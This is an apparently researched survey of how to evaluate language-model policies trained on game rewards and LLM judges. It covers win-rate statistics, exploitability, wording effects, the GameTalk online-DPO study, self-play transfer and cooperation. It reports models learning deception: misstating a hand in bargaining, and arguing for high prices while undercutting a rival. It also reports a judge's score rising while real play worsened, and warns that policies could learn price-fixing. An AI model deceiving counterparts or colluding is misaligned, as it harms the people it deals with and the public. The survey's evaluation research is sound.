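A designer who trains a policy on a judge's verdicts might claim that the judge scores the policy's reasoning higher, that the policy plays the training game better, that it plays new games better, or that it reasons better outside games. Each claim needs its own evidence. In the poker study by Dai and colleagues, the judge's score rose while the model's losses grew. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained against a fixed opponent played tic-tac-toe better than one trained by self-play, but was worse at Connect Four, a larger game of the same kind.

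| Claim | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The judge scores the reasoning higher | Have a judge that played no part in training score answers to unseen positions | Whether the moves are better |
| The policy plays the training game better | Play fixed opponents from both seats, grade moves with a solver, measure exploitability, rename the game | Whether the skill extends to other games |
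| It plays new games better | Use games with different rules and unfamiliar opponents | Whether it learned strategy or only how to follow rules |
| It reasons better outside games | Set maths or science questions with known answers | Whether other training would have helped as much |

### Games against fixed opponents

The most direct test of play is a match between the policy from before training and the policy from after it. If they are equally good and swap seats, each should win half the games. Suppose the trained policy's true win rate is *p*. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the match needs about

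$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

games. That is 190 games for a true win rate of 60 percent, 780 for 55 percent and 4,900 for 52 percent. If the two policies instead play a third player separately, each needs about twice as many games, because chance then affects both win rates.

Whether a model moves first or second can affect its score more than training does. One model that Yuan and colleagues trained played tic-tac-toe against a search program and scored 75.3 when it moved first and 32.1 when it moved second. Each policy should move first in half its games and second in the other half, and the designer should report the two scores separately.

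A weak opponent can hide large differences between players. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a model, one each on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They tested all three on Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, every copy won between 97.6 and 98.8 percent of games. When the copies played each other, the one trained on poker won 91.7 percent of games and the one trained on negotiation won 1.1 percent. A test therefore needs several opponents of different strengths, including some that the policy did not play against in training.

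### Solvers and exploitability

When a solver grades the moves, the average payoff lost per move is a better measure than the share of moves that match the solver's first choice, since a different move may be just as good. Neither measure shows whether the policy mixes its actions at the right rates.

In a game as small as Kuhn poker, a program can put the policy in every possible position many times, count its moves and calculate an opponent's best reply. Sampling error makes even a perfect policy look exploitable. If a policy bluffs with the jack at exactly the right rate, its estimated exploitability will still average about 0.013 chips per hand with 100 samples of that decision and about 0.004 with 1,000, compared with 0.11 for never bluffing. Running the same calculation on a simulated equilibrium player shows how much of the measured exploitability comes from sampling error.

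In larger games, the designer can freeze the policy and train an opponent to beat it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, in a bargaining game. After about 150 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano, sometimes by misstating which player had the better hand. Such a test can prove that a policy is exploitable but not that it is safe, since the opponent may have missed a weakness.

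### How test scores mislead

A policy may have memorised the solution to a famous game. Renaming the game and its actions while keeping the payoffs tests how much the policy depends on the wording. Piche and colleagues removed every mention of the prisoner's dilemma from their version of the game and called the two actions A and B. Changing the payoffs as well is a stricter test, because the memorised answer can then be wrong.

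Wording can have a very large effect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that presenting the same bluffing game differently raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to 65–67 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent. A designer who tested a policy with one wording before training and another afterwards could mistake a change like GPT-4o-mini's for learning.

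The audit corrects the first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's own benchmark, which covered 1,855 games among seven models. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and some models used up the limit before giving an answer. The software replaced the empty replies with fixed moves and scored those moves as if the models had chosen them. This affected every type of game and invalidated the results for one model, Kimi K2. A test of online DPO needs to count invalid replies separately, because the same error could easily distort its results. If training makes answers longer, more of them will hit the limit, and the score will change even if the policy's decisions haven't.

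The benchmark had also compared bluffing with the wrong equilibrium. In the bluffing game, each player receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points, and one who challenges an honest claim loses 2. The target of 34 percent came from a simplified model with different payoffs. Solving the real game gave this equilibrium strategy for claims:

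- **With a 1**, claim 5 or 6, each half the time.
- **With a 2**, claim 3 or 4, each half the time.
- **With a 3 or more**, tell the truth.

A claim of 3 or more is then a bluff one time in three, so a challenge earns 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, and the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often. Players in this equilibrium bluff in a third of all hands, which is close to the old target, but they bluff in two thirds of the hands with a 3 or lower and never with higher numbers. A model could therefore match the overall rate and still bluff with the wrong hands. Every model with enough valid data differed from the equilibrium in how often it bluffed with particular hands.

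Some researchers summarise strategic skill in a single fitted number, λ, by assuming that a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>λU</sup>, where *U* is the action's expected payoff. A higher λ means that the player favours actions with higher payoffs more strongly. But doubling every payoff halves the fitted λ even if the player's behaviour stays the same, so λ can't be meaningfully compared across games with different payoffs. The sampling temperature also changes λ.

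Two more errors came from the rules of the games. In a cooperative word game, both players received the same score, so every game counted as a draw and the results could not rank the models. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark had treated cooperation as a departure from the equilibrium that applies when players know the number of rounds. The models weren't told the number, so that equilibrium didn't apply. A designer should solve the game exactly as the software runs it and the prompt describes it.

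### Correct reasoning, wrong move

A model can work out the right move and then make another one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a task in which a model chooses 50 times among several buttons, each with an unknown average payout. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons it has tried less. It then presses the button with the highest score.

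Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. Its reasoning identified the right button 87 percent of the time. Even when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button in only 21 percent of cases. In 58 percent, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher figure, 64 percent.)

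A judge that graded only the calculation would have approved most of these replies. A useful DPO pair would contain two answers with the same correct calculation, where only the chosen answer acts on it, so that they differ in the step the model gets wrong. A program can measure the gap between the model's reasoning and its moves by extracting the move that the reasoning recommends and comparing it with the move the model makes.

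Training on real payouts narrowed the gap but did not close it. After reinforcement learning, the smallest Gemma2 model, with 2 billion parameters, tried 12 percent more of the buttons. Adding a reward for untried buttons raised the share it explored from 50 to 70 percent. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, training raised its average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. The model needed a list of legal moves in the prompt to reach these results.

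The button task has no opponent, so it shows a weakness in acting on a calculation, not in predicting other players. Foster's matching pennies experiment showed a similar weakness in newer models.

### Online DPO in conversational games

*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026), from the University of Cambridge, is the study closest to the full method. It used online DPO in games with stated payoffs, and an LLM judge supplied a small part of the reward. The judge checked whether messages sounded natural and did not assess strategy, so the study is only a partial exception to the lack of research on the combination.

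A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by playing against a frozen copy of itself. The players reasoned in private before each message or move. To create training data, the program started a conversation, stopped at one of the trained player's turns and copied the conversation into parallel branches. The player wrote a different response in each branch, and the conversations continued separately until the game ended. Each branch's final reward became the reward for the response at the branching point, and the model was trained only on those responses. The main experiments used eight responses at a time.

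DPO normally learns from two answers, so Conchello Vendrell and colleagues proposed three ways to use it with a group:

- **All pairs** applies the ordinary DPO loss to every pair of responses with different rewards.
- **All permutations** trains on the whole ranking at once.
- **Ranking with ties** does the same but lets several responses share a rank.

The ranking methods extend the Bradley-Terry model. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is beta times the log of the policy's probability for response *i* divided by the reference model's, then the probability of a ranking from best to worst is

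$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{s_i}}.$$

Each factor is the probability of picking the next response from those that remain. With only two responses, the formula gives the same probability as ordinary DPO. Using all pairs worked about as well as using all permutations. The researchers did not test ranking with ties, because their rewards almost never tied.

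#### Predicting the opponent or influencing it

Before comparing training methods, Conchello Vendrell and colleagues used GRPO to test different rewards. The game was rock-paper-scissors, except that the trained player could not throw paper and the opponent didn't know this. One extra reward was for predicting the opponent's move accurately, and another was for influence, measured as the highest average payoff available against the opponent's current move probabilities.

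| Reward | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3% | 33.6% | 49.1% |
| Game result | 41.7% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| Game result and prediction | 21.2% | 35.3% | 43.5% |
| Game result and influence | 56.1% | 28.1% | 15.8% |
| Game result, influence and natural wording | 56.9% | 26.1% | 17.1% |

Rewarding prediction made the model better at prediction but halved its wins compared with the game result alone. An inequality from the study helps to explain this. Let *U* be the player's true average payoff, *U*<sub>belief</sub> what it would earn if its prediction were right, *D* the KL divergence of the prediction from the opponent's real move probabilities, and *C* the range of possible payoffs. Then

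$$U_{\text{belief}} - C\sqrt{D/2} \;\le\; U \;\le\; \text{influence}.$$

Better prediction raises only the lower limit, and here it rose only slightly. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, *C* is 2. The prediction reward reduced *D* from 0.77 in the untrained model to 0.71, which raises the lower limit from 1.24 points below *U*<sub>belief</sub> to 1.19 points below it.

The restricted game also gives a simpler reason. A player without paper can at best draw against an opponent that always throws rock, even though that opponent is perfectly predictable. The influence reward instead favours conversations that make the opponent likely to throw paper, which scissors beats.

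In Strat-Reasoner, by contrast, rewarding accurate predictions helped. Several differences could explain this. Strat-Reasoner's judge graded predictions that the player had written before its move, whereas GameTalk obtained predictions with a separate prompt that left out the private reasoning, so better predictions would not necessarily affect the move. Strat-Reasoner also gave its judge little weight and tested the judge's contribution only in a cooperative game. No experiment has tested which of these differences matter.

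The win rates are also weak evidence that the models converse strategically. In another run, the researchers reduced the penalty for moving away from the reference model to a hundredth of its usual strength. The resulting model always threw scissors and won 57.9 percent of its games, slightly more than the models with the influence reward, though it also lost more often. The frozen opponent evidently threw paper too often, whereas an opponent that learned would switch to rock and win every round.

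#### DPO, GRPO and STaR

The main experiments used the game result, the influence reward and the judge's check for natural wording. They compared all-pairs DPO with GRPO and with STaR (self-taught reasoner), which trains the model to imitate whole conversations that earned the highest rewards. The rock-paper-scissors game now allowed paper. In the pricing game, which resembles the café example, players talk and set prices for up to five rounds, and the player with the lower price takes the whole market. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity and a price.

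| Training | Rock-paper-scissors, wins | Pricing, share of the maximum profit | Bargaining power (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 73.4% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 70.8% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| STaR | 51.1% | −0.05 | 0.34 |

DPO did best in the two more complex games and nearly matched GRPO in the simple one. STaR barely helped in pricing and bargaining, perhaps because it learns only from successes and settles on the first pattern that works. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that DPO benefits from comparing responses directly.

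The settings may have put GRPO at a disadvantage. Both methods used a beta of 0.1, but in GRPO beta multiplies a separate penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the same value does not allow the same amount of change as in DPO. When the researchers weakened the penalty in the restricted game, GRPO's average reward rose from 1.10 to 1.30. The ranking also depends on the measure. GRPO beat DPO in bargaining on a score that compares the player's payoff with its opponent's.

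Published examples suggest that the opponents were easy to beat. In one negotiation, the DPO-trained buyer got 15 pairs of boots for $8.33 each from a seller whose cost was $40 a pair. The seller lost about $475 on the deal and could have avoided the loss by refusing. In the first round of one pricing game, the opponent charged $150 and the trained player charged $110. The trained player took the whole market and earned $38,000, but it would have earned $59,645 by charging $149.

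DPO taught the model some deception, because a reward for influence does not distinguish honest persuasion from lying. In the pricing game, the model argued for high prices while undercutting its opponent. This strategy works against a trusting opponent, but the designer may not want a café owner's assistant to use it.

GameTalk shows that online DPO can improve results in conversational games when game-based rewards supply most of the signal. The trained model always spoke second and always played the buyer, so the study does not show how it would perform when speaking first or playing the seller. The study also did not test the model on new games or against stronger or human opponents.

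### Transfer after training on game results

An LLM judge makes errors, so using one for training is justified only if it leads to better play in new games than training on game results alone. Studies of self-play, which reward a model based on the results of games against itself, provide the baseline for this comparison.

| Study | Training games | New games | Result in the new games |
|---|---|---|---|
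| Liu and colleagues | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, negotiation | Snake, Pig Dice, Truth and Deception | 71.8% average wins, compared with 66.1% for an instruction-tuned model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Mini Hanabi | Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em, Simple Hanabi | Gains of up to 28.7 points |
| Wang and colleagues | One cooperative and one competitive word game | γ-Bench, a set of multi-agent tests | Better than standard training methods |

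The size of the self-play gain in Liu and colleagues' results depends on the baseline. Their base model, which had only pre-training, won 19.2 percent of the new games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and self-play appears to add more than 50 points to that. But the base model did worse than random play in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, which suggests that it often failed to follow the rules. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 66.1 percent of the new games. Over all six games, the instruction-tuned model won 57.6 percent and the self-play model won 59.5 percent, though the self-play model did 13 points worse in negotiation.

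Yuan and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a model already trained to follow instructions and reason. After self-play on all three training games, the model gained 28.7 points in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 in Simple Hanabi. Each test used 1,000 games and opponents that searched ahead or played an equilibrium strategy, so these results are stronger evidence of transfer between related games. Strat-Reasoner's gains in unseen games came from the same pairs of training and test games.

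The training opponent greatly affects transfer. The table gives results for models that Yuan and colleagues trained only on tic-tac-toe, moving first and second.

| Training opponent | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 75.3 / 32.1 | 30.7 / 14.9 |
| Fixed expert program | 88.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 5.7 |

A Kuhn poker specialist trained against a fixed expert scored zero in every other game, possibly because it no longer produced usable moves. Liu and colleagues also found that fixed opponents limit learning. A model that practised against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from zero to 62.5 percent, but its broader reasoning improved less than with self-play. GameTalk's frozen opponent could have had the same effect, and its tests would not detect this.

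*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why self-play works well for preference training. Its method, SCO-PAL, estimates a move's value by how often players who made it in the same position went on to win. It then trains with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from compared pairs. The untrained model won 57 percent of games against random play and only 5 percent against the strongest search program. Games against strong opponents produced too few good moves to learn from, while self-play produced a balance of good and bad ones. Copying the scarce examples to balance the data made results worse.

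SCO-PAL won 54.8 percent of its games against a 2024 version of GPT-4. If the test covered 100 games of each of the six types, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the advantage could be very small. Training and testing used the same six games, so the result gives no evidence of transfer to new ones.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the learning itself more strategic with foresight policy optimisation (FoPO), which adds a correction to each update. The correction estimates how a change in the player's policy would alter the opponent's next update, and how the opponent's changed policy would then affect the player's reward. They tested FoPO with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and report that it transferred better than standard reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned models on 20 Questions and Guess My City, which require deduction but little thought about what an opponent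 will do. This kind of control can show whether the strategic part of a game matters.

#### Reasoning outside games

Liu and colleagues also tested their models on eight sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. The table compares self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
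| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that had already received further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Developers normally apply DPO to models that have had such training, so the smaller gains are a better guide to what they can expect.

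The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for shared habits in the games and the maths answers. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72 percent of late games and 71 percent of maths answers. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 percent of games but only 28 percent of maths answers, where it is less often useful. These labels depend on GPT-4.1's judgement, and they do not prove that the habits caused the better scores.

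The model from Yuan and colleagues improved by 2 points on average when it answered questions alone, and by 3 to 3.5 points in systems where several copies debated or worked together. Their largest reported gain, 10 points on a maths competition, was three more correct answers out of 30. When the model worked alone on the same competition, it solved one problem fewer after training than before. They suggest that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for teamwork, but in the teamwork system the specialist in Kuhn poker, a competitive game, had the same average score as the specialist in Hanabi, a cooperative one.

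These results don't show what a judge would add, although *Stratagem* combines game outcomes with a judge to encourage this kind of transfer. A fair test would train four copies of one instruction-tuned model with the same number of answers. Three would train on the same games, one learning from game outcomes, another from a judge, and the third from both. The fourth, a control, would practise a single-player game. All four would then play games that none of them had seen.

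### When higher payoffs lead to worse outcomes

A policy can improve its own decisions and still make everyone worse off. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on the prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, all played over repeated rounds. They used self-play and a version of GRPO that rewarded each player's own payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The models cooperated more in this game at first, but in every game they ended up with the low payoffs of two greedy players.

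Rewarding the sum of both players' payoffs produced models that cooperated fully with each other, but greedy opponents took everything from them. Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, an existing method that they adapted to language models. It changes the advantage that training assigns to each action. For player 1 at round *t*, the new advantage is

$$A^1_t + c\,\gamma\,A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k.$$

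*A*<sup>1</sup> and *A*<sup>2</sup> measure how much better than expected an action turned out for each player, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and *c* sets the strength of the added term. If earlier rounds went better than expected for player 1, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that also benefit player 2, but if they went worse, the sum is negative and training reinforces actions that hurt player 2. Player 1 therefore learns to return both good and bad treatment.

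In the prisoner's dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a bargaining game without messages, they earned about 86 percent of the payoff available from full cooperation and lost little to greedy opponents. In the bargaining game with messages, six of eight training runs reached high joint payoffs. Piche and colleagues froze the six successful models and trained new opponents against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponents learned to cooperate because exploiting the frozen models did not increase their payoffs.

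The models played the same games in training and testing, so the greed is a side effect of the training and not evidence of transfer to other situations. It is still a reason to test a trained policy with a copy of itself, a cooperative partner, a greedy partner and an opponent trained to exploit it. A policy could earn a high average payoff with one of these players and still have a serious problem with another.

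The designer also has to decide whose payoff counts. If both cafés used the same policy and it learned to keep prices high, the owners would earn more at their customers' expense. An agreement between the owners to keep prices high would usually be illegal price-fixing.
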